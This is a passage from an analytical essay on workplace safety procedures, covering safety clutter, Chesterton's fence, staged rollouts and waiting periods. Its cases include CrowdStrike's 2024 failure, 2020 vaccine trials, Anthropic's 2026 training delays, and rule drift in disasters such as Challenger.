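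The distinction matters because companies should repair conditional clutter but remove pure clutter. If a company abolishes its near-miss reports because nobody reads them, it saves some time but loses the warnings. It would do better to collect fewer reports and make someone responsible for acting on them. In both studies, though, the researchers sorted practices by what participants told them, and in the Colorado study also by what one observer saw. Neither team measured whether any practice prevented injuries. Both teams also chose participants for variety, so their results do not show how common each kind of clutter is.

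### How much harm clutter does

The best-supported drawback is lost time. A worker in the Colorado study spent more than an hour and a half every morning on four overlapping forms. One RMIT interviewee said that in some weeks he spent perhaps 70 per cent of his time on administration and the rest on site. Rae has come across supervisors who leave the shop floor at midday to prepare the next day's paperwork. Workers are plausibly less safe when their supervisor is in an office, but neither construction study shows what people would have done with the lost time. Raheemy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries.

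The claim that clutter makes people cynical has weaker support. Workers in the Colorado study complained of pointless tasks. The RMIT team interviewed representatives of companies, unions and regulators rather than a sample of workers. Some of these representatives said clutter had damaged workers' trust in management. Rae calls the evidence for a link between clutter and disengagement fairly anecdotal. Causation could also run the other way, since workers who already distrust management may be quicker to call its procedures useless.

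Clutter may also produce *surface compliance*, in which people complete the record of a check without doing the check. *Safety clutter and what to do about it* (Provan, 2020) describes a mine whose managers were proud of their Take 5 cards. Provan and the staff reviewed about 8,000 cards from one month and found two that identified a hazard. The same worker had filled in both, on consecutive days, because a machine was broken. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job had to be done, so he did it and ticked the boxes to say that all was well.

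This evidence comes from one site, and Provan reported it in a talk, but it is a count, so it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the cards. Some workers may have spotted a hazard because of the card, fixed it and then ticked "safe", so the count may understate the benefit. That cannot explain the third day, when the worker knew about the hazard and the card did not stop him. A manager who saw only the full box of cards would have thought the mine was well protected. Sidney Dekker, a co-author of the 2018 paper, warns of such false confidence in a chapter on what he calls "safety theater" (Dekker, 2025, *Now playing*).

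Provan went further in his talk, claiming that clutter makes organisations less safe overall. He pointed out that several countries recorded their highest number of workplace deaths in a decade or more in 2019, although companies had kept adding safety work. That doesn't show the safety work was to blame, because there might have been even more deaths without it, or industries may have taken on more dangerous jobs. Three years later Rae was more careful, and said the researchers had the least evidence about harm. Stronger evidence would have to come from experiments that remove rules, such as a project at an Australian water utility covered in Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering*.

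### Whether workers can recognise clutter

Most of the evidence is opinion, so the concept depends heavily on whether the people who do the work can tell a useless procedure from a useful one. There is good reason to doubt that they can when the hazard is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a permit for welding prevents one death in every 100,000 jobs. A welder who does 250 jobs a year for 30 years does 7,500 jobs, so the chance that the permit ever saves anyone on those jobs is about 7 per cent. Thirteen out of fourteen welders could truthfully say at retirement that the permit had never made any difference. Yet a firm with 400 such welders does 100,000 jobs a year, so dropping the permit would lead to about one more death a year.

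Workers can also misjudge hazards they meet every day. In *Catching them at it*, Iszatt-White (2007) studied why British road-maintenance crews broke safety rules and found that the crews underestimated some risks even though the outcomes were known.

Healthcare workers have complaints similar to those of builders, but both groups could be wrong. PSNet's *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value* (2023) summarises a survey of staff in Britain and Australia, who often named paperwork, duplication and "intentional rounding", in which nurses visit each patient at set times, as low-value. A nurse may make hundreds of rounds on which nothing is wrong. The survey can show that nurses find the rounds a poor use of their time, but not whether the rounds occasionally prevent a fall.

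Experts also disagree about which safety activities work. Provan asked a safety team of about 150 people at a large company to rate about 25 of its activities by how much they reduced risk. By his account, at least half of the team did not accept that half of the activities helped.

Defenders of the concept can reply that the people who do the work know which steps don't make it safer. They know whether anybody looks at the machine before ticking the box, and whether the briefing repeats what they heard an hour earlier. Managers often don't know these things, partly because workers have reason to praise a safety manager's ideas to his face. Rae therefore suggests asking workers to name the stupidest thing the company requires of them, which invites a specific complaint.

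The reply is right about how people carry out a procedure. A check that everyone ticks without looking misses every hazard, so its risk achievement worth is 1, meaning that removing it would not change the risk, however severe the accident it was meant to prevent. Workers can report that nobody looks without knowing how rare the accident is. But they are much less able to judge a check that they perform properly and that never finds anything, because a useful check against a rare disaster can also find nothing for years.

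One crew's experience may not apply to another. Provan describes workers who fill in a week of Take 5 cards over a beer on Sunday, and others in the same organisation who use the card to discuss the job and change how they do it. Even if the cards make no crew safer, the hazards remain, and the mine still needed a way to keep people off a broken machine.

### Chesterton's fence

In *The Thing* (1929), the English writer G. K. Chesterton gave the classic argument against removing a rule just because you don't know its purpose. He imagined a fence across a road. One reformer sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser one refuses to let him until he has found out what the fence is for, because somebody took the trouble to build it and presumably had a reason. Once the first reformer knows the reason, he may be allowed to remove the fence.

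Lim and colleagues have a similar worry about clutter, because nobody has properly tested what happens when companies remove supposedly useless practices, and some of these may provide important protection. The Colorado group found that much of today's clutter began as a sensible answer to a real problem, so it is worth asking whether the problem still exists.

Provan describes a company that required drivers to fill in a form before a long journey, with their route and where they would take a break, and a manager to sign it. The company later fitted its vehicles with trackers and staffed a control room around the clock, but it kept the form. When Provan asked why, the staff soon agreed that they probably no longer needed it. One of the RMIT interviewees told almost the same story, which may mean that the mistake is common or that the story has spread.

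The tracker does part of the form's job by showing where everyone is, but it neither makes drivers plan rest nor gives managers a chance to stop an exhausted driver from setting off. If the form was there to prevent fatigue, scrapping it would remove that protection, unless managers were already signing every form without reading it. The company has to ask Chesterton's question about the form's purpose first, and then find out whether the form still serves that purpose.

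The argument puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a rule, which is the same asymmetry that lets clutter build up. Sometimes nobody can discover why a rule exists, and sometimes the only reason was that an investigator felt obliged to recommend something. If a company keeps every rule whose origin it cannot trace, its worst-documented rules will last the longest. A fairer version would require the company to search seriously for the reason behind a rule, with a deadline, and then let it decide based on what it has found.

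Rae would shift part of the burden to the people who add rules. He argues that one accident is poor evidence for a general remedy, so investigators should describe the problem and leave the company to compare and test possible solutions. A known hazard may remain during the trials, but a company could reduce that risk by immediately adopting a temporary rule, with an expiry date and a note of the failure it is meant to prevent.

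AI developers can follow Chesterton's advice more easily than railways or builders can. Their safety frameworks are only a few years old, so most of the people who wrote the procedures are probably still available to explain them. This will become harder as staff leave, unless companies write the reasons down.

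## When waiting is itself a protection

Whether a waiting period protects anyone depends on what people do during it. The wait is easy to mistake for needless delay because the model often doesn't change in that time.

### Four kinds of delay

A release schedule usually includes four kinds of delay. *Queueing* is time in which finished work waits for someone to act on it, such as test results that an executive has not yet read. *Needless sequence* is time a team spends waiting for another team whose results it does not need. *Evidence time* is time in which faults can appear, in tests or in real use. *Preparation time* lets people put other defences in place, for example by repairing software that the new model could help criminals break into.

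Suppose the invented company takes 60 days to bring its next model from the end of training to all its users.

| Step | Days | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|
| The company's staff red-team the model | 14 | Evidence |
| Outside testers begin once the red-teaming is over | 14 | Needless sequence |
| The results wait for an executive | 10 | Queueing |
| Vetted software makers use the model to find and repair holes in their products | 15 | Preparation |
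| One per cent of users get the model | 7 | Evidence |

If the outside testers work alongside the red team and the executive reads the results the day they arrive, the schedule shrinks to 36 days and the company learns just as much. Dropping the last two steps instead would save almost as much time, 22 days, but it would leave the software unrepaired and expose every user to it at once.

If tests overlap and the red team finds a hole that makes engineers retrain the model, the outside testers will have spent days on a version that nobody will release, and they must repeat some of the work. This costs the company money but doesn't weaken protection, as long as somebody does repeat the work. Waiting for approval can also help by accident, when staff keep using the model in the meantime and find a fault. A company that wants to find such faults would find more of them by scheduling the tests.

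Critics of AI regulation often have queues in mind. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in August 2026 that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the American licensing offices known for long lines. He predicted that models would sit in queues for testing and approval (Fortune, 2026). Those queues would protect nobody, and a law could limit them by giving the agency enough staff and a deadline. A fixed waiting period doesn't create a queue, because it ends on a known date whether or not an official is free.

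### How much use a staged rollout needs

A developer can calculate how much evidence time a staged rollout needs. Let *p* be the probability that a fault appears in any one conversation. If conversations are independent, the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−*pn*</sup> when *p* is small. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once, the developer needs that figure to fall to 5 per cent:

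e<sup>−*pn*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* = ln 20 / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*

A fault that appears in one conversation in 100,000 takes about 300,000 conversations to find. If a service handles ten million conversations a day and sends 1 per cent of them to the new model, the model reaches that number in three days. A fault ten times rarer takes thirty days to find at the same share, but three days at 10 per cent. This is a reason to widen access in steps. After 300,000 conversations without the fault, a developer can also be 95 per cent confident that its rate is below one in 100,000, a result statisticians call the "rule of three".

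Staging reduces how often the fault occurs between its first appearance and the moment when somebody understands it and withdraws the model. It does not reveal the fault after fewer conversations, and a full release would reach 300,000 conversations in about 43 minutes. But if understanding the fault and withdrawing the model takes two days, the fault occurs another 200 times in that period with a full release and about twice with a 1 per cent release. The slower a company is to notice and react, the more it gains from staging.

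The calculation holds only if somebody recognises the fault whenever it appears. A user who gets a wrong drug dose in a confident tone may not complain, and one who gets help with a weapon won't. If people recognise only one occurrence in fifty, the developer needs 15 million conversations, or 150 days at 1 per cent. It can shorten the wait by paying reviewers to read a sample of conversations. If this raises the rate to one in two, the wait falls to six days.

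Some harms take months to develop, so even a hundred million conversations in one day would not reveal them. For example, someone may slowly come to rely on a chatbot instead of friends, or follow its financial advice for half a year before the losses show. A developer unwilling to wait six months before widening access can keep following its first users afterward and make sure it can still withdraw the model.

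The method also works only if a single occurrence of the fault is tolerable. If the first occurrence might be an epidemic, evaluations and classifiers have to prevent it before anyone outside the developer gets access. An early sample also isn't much help against deliberate attackers, who may not be among the first 1 per cent or may wait.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells software called Falcon that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. On July 19, 2024, the company sent out an update that left customers' computers crashing and restarting over and over. Microsoft estimated that it affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices, but according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* they included machines at hospitals and airlines.

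CrowdStrike already used staged rollouts for new versions of Falcon's code. Its own employees ran each version first, then early adopters, then everyone else, and cautious customers could stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company did not stage releases of "rapid response content", small files that Falcon uses to recognize new attacks. Releasing these files quickly was useful because attackers change their methods quickly, and the company regarded the files as data rather than code.

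The fault had existed since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces it to a new template for detecting attacks, which defined 21 inputs although Falcon's code supplied only 20. The engineers' test files had a wildcard in the 21st place, which matches any value, so Falcon never tried to read the missing input. A stress test in March and four releases in March and April succeeded for the same reason. One of the files sent out on July 19 was the first to require a specific 21st value. The company's automatic validator approved it because the validator was also built to expect 21 inputs. Falcon then tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

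The tests, the validator and the clean record gave CrowdStrike's managers reasons to trust the file, but all three depended on nobody having used the 21st input, so this was a common-cause failure. A staged rollout would not have depended on that, because the file would have crashed real computers regardless of what the engineers had assumed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed, and it took until July 29 for about 99 per cent of Falcon installations to be back online. The fault could affect almost any computer that loaded the file, so *p* was close to 1, and releasing the file to a handful of machines first would have revealed the fault within minutes. A first stage of 1 per cent would have been far larger than necessary, but it would still have limited the damage to roughly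 85,000 computers. The update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so an hour's delay would probably have done customers very little harm.

CrowdStrike now sends each such file to a small test group and then to successively larger groups. It waits between groups to collect data, a period engineers call "bake-in time." Customers can also choose when to accept the files. This account comes from CrowdStrike itself, though the company hired two outside firms to review its code and quality checks.

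An AI developer could make the same mistake with a change that seems too small to release in stages, such as a new line in a model's system prompt. The developer would probably take longer to notice, because a crashed computer is obvious, whereas users may be happy for weeks with a model that has started to write slightly less secure code.

### How vaccine makers saved time in 2020

COVID-19 vaccines show how much time a company can save without giving up evidence. Vaccine development normally takes many years. A company tests a candidate on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then tens of thousands, and usually sets up mass production only when success looks likely. Most candidates fail and each stage costs more than the last, so this order protects investors as well as volunteers.

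In 2020 the companies overlapped these stages. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech combined all three phases of human testing into one continuous trial. Moderna started its large trial in July while still following volunteers in its medium-sized one. Several companies, many of them with government money, also began manufacturing doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked. If a vaccine failed, they would have to throw the doses away. This risked money but not patients, because the public could not get the doses until the results were in.

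The companies kept the large trials. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people and Pfizer about 44,000, and half of them received a placebo. Both companies then had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. Pfizer's final analysis depended on 170 cases, of which 162 were in the placebo group. High infection rates that autumn produced those cases sooner, which no amount of money could have done. Before considering emergency authorisation, American regulators also wanted at least half of the volunteers to have been observed for two months after their last dose. Most serious reactions to vaccines appear within a few weeks.

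The first authorisations came about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The companies had shortened the gaps between trials, but they still gave the vaccine to dozens of people before giving it to thousands. Starting with a small group was needed because it protected the volunteers.

Even trials of this size were too small to detect the rarest side effects. About 22,000 people received Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in its main trial, which by the rule of three was enough to detect a reaction that affects one person in about 7,000. In April 2021 the United States paused use of the vaccine after six cases of a rare, dangerous type of blood clot among some 6.8 million doses. A trial would have needed more than three million vaccinated people to be likely to detect a reaction that rare. No country would have waited for such a trial during a pandemic, so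 regulators had to rely on monitoring after release to detect these reactions.

AI developers can save time in the same way. While a model is still in training, they can strengthen the security around its weights, hire the staff who will monitor it and let outside testers practise on early versions. If the finished model differs from what they expected, some of that work will be wasted, but they will have shortened the schedule without skipping a test.

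### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced two delays of its own and proposed a legal waiting period for the whole industry. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is worried about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build better versions of themselves, faster and faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but he wants companies to slow down enough to develop AI safely. He believes today's models cannot build their successors without human help but may be able to soon.

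Under the new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt and, according to Business Today's *Why Anthropic is slowing down its next AI model*, can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment.

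Anthropic also delayed the *pre-training* of its next model, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Pre-training will begin in January rather than November, a delay of at least six weeks, or later if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. He said the delay was meant to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its *alignment*, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

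The proposed law would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a hostile article. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study each model before it helped build the next.

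The pre-training delay gives Anthropic time to prepare, and the company appears to have used it. It moved dozens of engineers to security, alignment and monitoring, set up restricted computing systems for its most sensitive weights, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. The number of fixes alone is weak evidence of better security, since thousands of them may have been trivial. A better measure would be whether hired attackers find it harder to reach the weights in January than they did in November.

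The 14-day wait is harder to classify. It provides time to gather evidence if testers study the new model during those two weeks and can postpone its use in research. Otherwise, it only delays everything by two weeks, which might still help outsiders prepare, but not much.

### Objections to the waiting period

Many critics think the 14-day wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. With one wait per generation, the total delay would be 84 days.

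Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a simulation. They used a model, built by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, of how quickly AI might progress once it automates its own research. A 14-day wait delayed the arrival of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In his first essay on the subject, in September, Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two".

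The exact figures deserve little trust because they describe a process nobody has yet observed, but the reasoning behind them is convincing. A waiting period on a new model slows research only by withholding the extra speed that model would add over the old one. The wait would therefore slow research more after a sudden leap in ability, when people would most need the time.

Lifland (2026), writing for the same forecasting group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts without arguing that careful work and moderate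 caution can make the risk acceptable. If that claim is wrong, two weeks of testing might reveal a problem that nobody knows how to fix.

Outsiders also have trouble checking whether the delays are real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. That choice matters because a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful. As evidence in Anthropic's favour, the article mentions that the company told prospective investors in an October legal filing that it had delayed pre-training by more than a month. A false statement there could have brought it legal trouble.

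annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, had proposed a version that would be easier to check. A developer would send an auditor a *hash*, a short code that identifies one exact set of weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The law would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The hash proves which version the developer had and when the clock started. Because the rule would forbid all other internal use, the auditor would not have to judge whether a research project was about safety or capability, although somebody would still have to decide what counts as a safety test. In an emergency the auditor could release one named version early, for instance to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

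Industry critics object mainly to the proposed law. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that Amodei says a lot about how to control AI but nothing about how to control the officials who could block it. He also expects large companies to shape the rules to keep smaller ones out. Freedom Bunker adds that the law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei himself calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up much of a leader's advantage. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap between the recommended 60 to 90 days and Anthropic's own 14 days to pressure from investors and rivals.

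### How to tell whether 14 days is enough

Anthropic could begin by checking its records for how many days after the end of each past model's training someone discovered each serious fault. Suppose staff found seven out of ten faults within 14 days and nine out of ten within 60. Waiting 60 days instead of 14 would then have caught two more out of ten before the model began to help build its successor, and the company could weigh that benefit against the extra 46 days.

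The records would leave out faults that nobody has found yet. They might also make a 14-day wait look more effective than it is, because they come from a time when many researchers began using a new model soon after training and found faults in their ordinary work. Under the new rule, fewer people will use a model in its first two weeks, so the same faults may take longer to find unless testers make up for the lost use.

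If testers set the model 1,000 tasks a day, they complete 14,000 in two weeks and, by the rule of three, will probably see any fault that occurs more often than once in about 4,700 tasks. In 60 days, they would probably see any fault that occurs more often than once in 20,000. They could reach the same figure in 14 days by running about 4,300 tasks a day, so for faults of this kind a company with enough computers can test more instead of waiting longer.

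Extra computers do not help find faults that develop slowly. A 14-day test cannot catch a model that goes wrong only in the third week of a project, however many copies are running. annawang expects more capable models to have more of these faults, and mentions long tasks, memory that builds up over time, and large groups of models working together. If Anthropic plans to give a model month-long projects, it needs at least a month of testing to observe a whole one.

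Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait over time. It could announce now what would make it do so, such as the discovery of a serious fault between day 15 and day 60. Outsiders could then check whether it kept its word, provided that someone independent, such as the METR evaluators who now assess its models and safety practices, could see when each fault was found.

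## Following rules, adapting them, and drifting away from them

Staff rarely follow a written procedure exactly. A departure can be a skilled correction or the start of an accident, and people disagree about which to expect. *Working to rule or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) contrasts two views of rules that recur in research since 1986.

On the compliance view, experts work out the safest way to do a job, managers impose it on the workforce, and violations are bad behaviour that managers should suppress. On the adaptation view, rules are local know-how, the people who do the work are the real experts, and much of their skill lies in fitting rules to situations that nobody foresaw.

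### The case for each view

The compliance view is strongest where workers cannot learn a rule's value from their own experience, as with the welding permit that prevents one death in 100,000 jobs. Rules also let people predict what others will do. A country can choose either side of the road, as long as every driver uses the same one. *Safety regulation*, by Hale, Borys and Adams, adds that rules help in emergencies, when there is little time to work out a response. It also points out that an inspector can check whether a machine's guard is in place without waiting for an accident.

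The adaptation view starts from the fact that no rule covers every case. Employees can bring a workplace to a standstill by doing exactly what the rules require, which is why unions use "working to rule" as a form of protest. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes aircraft mechanics who may have half an hour to get a plane with many faults ready for its next flight, sometimes without the right tools. Their supervisors take a signature to mean that the mechanic followed the procedure, while the mechanics take it to mean that they got the job done despite these obstacles. Dekker also cites the aircraft carriers that high-reliability researchers admired. When heavier aircraft arrived, no manual explained how to fit them into existing routines, so crews worked it out at sea and wrote little of it down.

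Dekker also objects to the usual evidence for compliance. A study for an aircraft manufacturer identified pilots' departures from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. But if, to use invented figures, crews depart from procedure on 60 per cent of the flights that crash and 60 per cent of those that land safely, the departures don't explain the crashes. Dekker cites research that found departures about as common before safe outcomes as before accidents. This is a good reason to distrust accident reports that give a pilot's rule-breaking as the whole explanation. It does not show that departures are harmless, because an average over all of them could hide a few deadly ones.

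Most workplaces combine fixed rules with staff judgment. Hartley, Dainty and colleagues interviewed and observed people in healthcare, construction and logistics for *The fog of work*. Organisations relied more on fixed rules where conditions were controlled, and more on the judgment of experienced staff where conditions kept changing. Delivery drivers, for example, had formal training in lifting, but they asked for help with a heavy load only if a colleague was nearby and not busy. The researchers thought such adjustments need not make work less safe, but a back injury can take years to develop, and an observer who stays 25 days would miss it.

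A company can also choose how specific to make a rule. An AI developer might set a goal, such as preventing anyone from getting a model's help with a pathogen. It might prescribe a process, such as assessing risk before each release, or an action, such as attacking the safeguard classifier for two weeks. Hale and colleagues argue that rules about actions are the easiest to check but have the most exceptions, and that following one can occasionally be dangerous.

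### Managing rules and their exceptions

Hale and Borys propose a cycle that draws on both views and involves the people who have to follow the rules. In the version that Hale and colleagues set out, it has nine steps:

1. Supervisors monitor how people use a rule and give them feedback.
2. Managers evaluate whether the rule works, and why people break it.
3. They enforce the rule if it is good.
4. Staff carry it out and deal with exceptions.
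5. Managers redesign or scrap a rule that is bad or superfluous.
6. To redesign one, they study the activity, list how it could go wrong, and decide which protections need a written rule at all.
7. They write the rule with the people who will use it.
8. They test it, approve it and file it where others can find it.
9. They train people to use it and to adapt it.

Suppose the invented company requires its staff to spend two weeks attacking its classifier before every release, and a team asks to skip this for an update that only changes the model's tone. A manager who grants the exception also submits it for evaluation. If teams make the same request every month, the company can test whether tone changes ever weaken the classifier, and rewrite the rule if they don't.

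The cycle also gives managers a regular chance to retire rules, which audits and accident investigations rarely do. But Hale and Borys proposed it as a method still to be tested in the field, and it works only if the company can change its rules. When a regulator imposes detailed rules, the company can't redesign or scrap them, and staff may follow their wording but ignore their purpose. Developers can still carry out most of the cycle under New York's law because they write their own frameworks.

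### Blame for following and blame for adapting

Dekker describes a *double bind* for anyone whose procedure may not fit the situation. If people die, investigators can blame someone who followed the procedure for being inflexible, or someone who adapted it for breaking the rules.

His main example is Swissair Flight 111, which was flying from New York to Geneva in September 1998 when its pilots noticed a burning smell and then smoke. The co-pilot wanted to descend fast and suggested dumping fuel early so that the plane would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too quickly, insisted on working through the smoke and fire checklists, and put off the decision about fuel. The fire spread, and the plane crashed into the sea near Halifax, killing all 229 people on board.

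The case is weaker than it looks because Dekker relies on a newspaper's account, and Canadian investigators later concluded that the crew could not have landed in time even if they had headed for Halifax as fast as possible when they first reported the smoke. But it does show how little people may know when they have to choose, since the pilots could not tell how bad the fire was or whether they could safely skip a step.

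The 1949 Mann Gulch fire in Montana killed 13 firefighters. Dekker notes that the men who died had followed the rule of carrying their tools everywhere, even as they ran. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, burned a patch of grass and lay down in the ashes, and the main fire passed around him. He had called his men to join him, but they had never seen anyone do this and ran on.

An adaptation went wrong in 1999 at Tokaimura, a Japanese plant that made nuclear fuel. The approved procedure used equipment shaped to prevent a chain reaction. To save time, the company let workers mix uranium in steel buckets instead, and the workers then departed further from the procedure by pouring the mixture into a wide tank. They put in about 16 kilograms of uranium, although the limit was 2.4. A chain reaction began, and two of the three workers died.

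A little arithmetic shows why stricter enforcement does not remove the double bind. Let *p* be the probability that a rule does not fit the situation, *F* the harm from following a rule that does not fit, and *D* the harm from departing from one that does. Someone who wants to minimise the expected harm departs from the rule if

*pF* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or *p* > *D* / (*D* + *F*).

If *F* is nine times *D*, she departs from the rule once she thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it does not fit. If her managers punish every departure, she will count the punishment as part of *D*. If that makes *D* as large as *F*, she will wait until she is more than 50 per cent sure that the rule does not fit, and in a fire she may not have time to wait. But if a company never enforces its rules, staff will depart from good ones on a whim.

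Changing the level of punishment reduces one error but increases the other. A company can reduce both by helping staff judge better whether a rule fits. Dekker therefore recommends that organisations study why practice differs from procedure, and train people to adapt. One researcher he cites noticed that overloaded pilots drop some tasks, and suggested that airlines decide in advance which tasks pilots should drop first and have them practise doing so. Dekker concedes that nobody yet knows much about how to teach adaptation in general.

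### How a needed procedure comes to look useless

*Drift* is the gradual move of actual practice away from the written procedure, usually under pressure of time or cost. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains it by picturing work as movement within a space that has three boundaries: bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers push work away from bankruptcy and staff look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move work towards the accident boundary. People continually try small variations and keep the ones that save time or money, and most of the time they cannot see how close they are to that boundary.

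Overlapping barriers make drift harder to see, because nothing happens when one fails and the others hold. How much one department can safely relax also depends on what other departments have already done. At the invented company, whose evaluation and classifier share a blind spot, dropping evaluation adds 0.228 harms a year if monitoring works, and 0.76 if the monitoring staff have quietly stopped reading their alerts. The product managers who want to drop evaluation may not know which figure applies. If monitoring still works, the first year without evaluation has about a 65 per cent chance of passing without harm, which would seem to vindicate the cut.

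Rasmussen's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open in 1987 and capsized, killing 193 people. He traced the disaster to decisions about ship design, cargo, passenger numbers, scheduling and the harbour. People in different departments had made these decisions at different times, each to save money or time, and none of them could see all the decisions together. Rasmussen thought that in such cases, if the last mistake were prevented, another would set off the accident instead.

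Rasmussen doubted two common remedies. A wider safety margin encourages the overcompensation that Sagan described, as when drivers with better brakes take more risks. Safety campaigns counter the other pressures only while they last. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise near it. That is easier for a driver on a skid pan than for an AI developer, which may not know where its boundary lies.

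In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer turned organisational researcher, described a related process he called *practical drift*. Planners write rules for the worst case, in which several units depend closely on one another. On most days the units don't depend on one another this closely, so the rules seem excessive and each unit adapts them to its own work. The adaptations cause harm only when the units do depend closely on one another and each assumes that the others are following the written rules.

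In Snook's case, two American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq on April 14, 1994, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopter crews had long used a different electronic identification code and radio frequency from the ones the fighter pilots used in the area. This had caused no trouble while the two groups kept out of each other's way. That morning the fighters' electronic check did not identify the helicopters as friendly, and the pilots mistook them for Iraqi ones. Dekker relates that headquarters in Europe soon sent out new rules, several inches thick, to guarantee that it would never happen again. Rules written in reaction to an accident also cover the worst case, so they give units more to drift away from.

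### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Two rubber seals called O-rings closed each joint, and the second was meant to hold if the first failed.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the leak to a faulty design. It concluded that managers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, first failed to recognise the fault, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

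Engineers first found an O-ring eroded by hot gas after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design allowed for no erosion. In December 1982, after tests had cast doubt on the second ring as a backup, NASA put the O-rings in its "Criticality 1" category, for parts that have no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such a joint, so officials signed a *waiver*, which is an authorised, recorded decision not to apply a procedure in a given case.

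Damage to the rings became common from 1984. Thiokol's engineers analysed it and concluded that a ring could lose much more rubber and still seal. They began to predict some erosion on each flight, and when the erosion roughly matched their prediction, they took this as confirmation that they understood the problem. After a flight in spring 1985, they found that one primary seal had failed completely and that hot gas had reached the backup.

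In July NASA responded with a *launch constraint*, which was supposed to stop flights until the problem had been dealt with. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall centre, could waive it, and according to the Presidential Commission he did so regularly. Shuttles flew six times under these waivers before the Challenger disaster, and the senior officials who approved Challenger's final launch did not know about them.

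Each safe return made the next waiver easier to justify. In one test, a ring failed only when testers cut it about three times as deep as the worst erosion on an earlier flight, and managers called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, replied that a safety factor describes how much extra load a part can take while it works as designed. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary truck, the engineers have made a mistake, even though the bridge is still standing.

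The shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster didn't prove much either. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a chance of disaster as high as one in eight per flight. Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the chance at one in 100,000.

The forecast for the launch was unusually cold. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, describes how Thiokol's engineers warned the evening before the launch that the cold might stop the O-rings from working. They wanted to wait until the rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest earlier flight. Marshall's managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's executives then overruled the engineers. The Presidential Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference call.

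The evidence did look weak that evening, because the engineers concentrated on flights with damage. Some of those had launched in warm weather, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The engineers would have learned more by including the undamaged flights. According to the commission's findings, printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986), only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above had damaged O-rings, but all three colder launches did. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the three coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage was about 2 per cent. Challenger took off at 36°F, 15 degrees colder than any launch before it.

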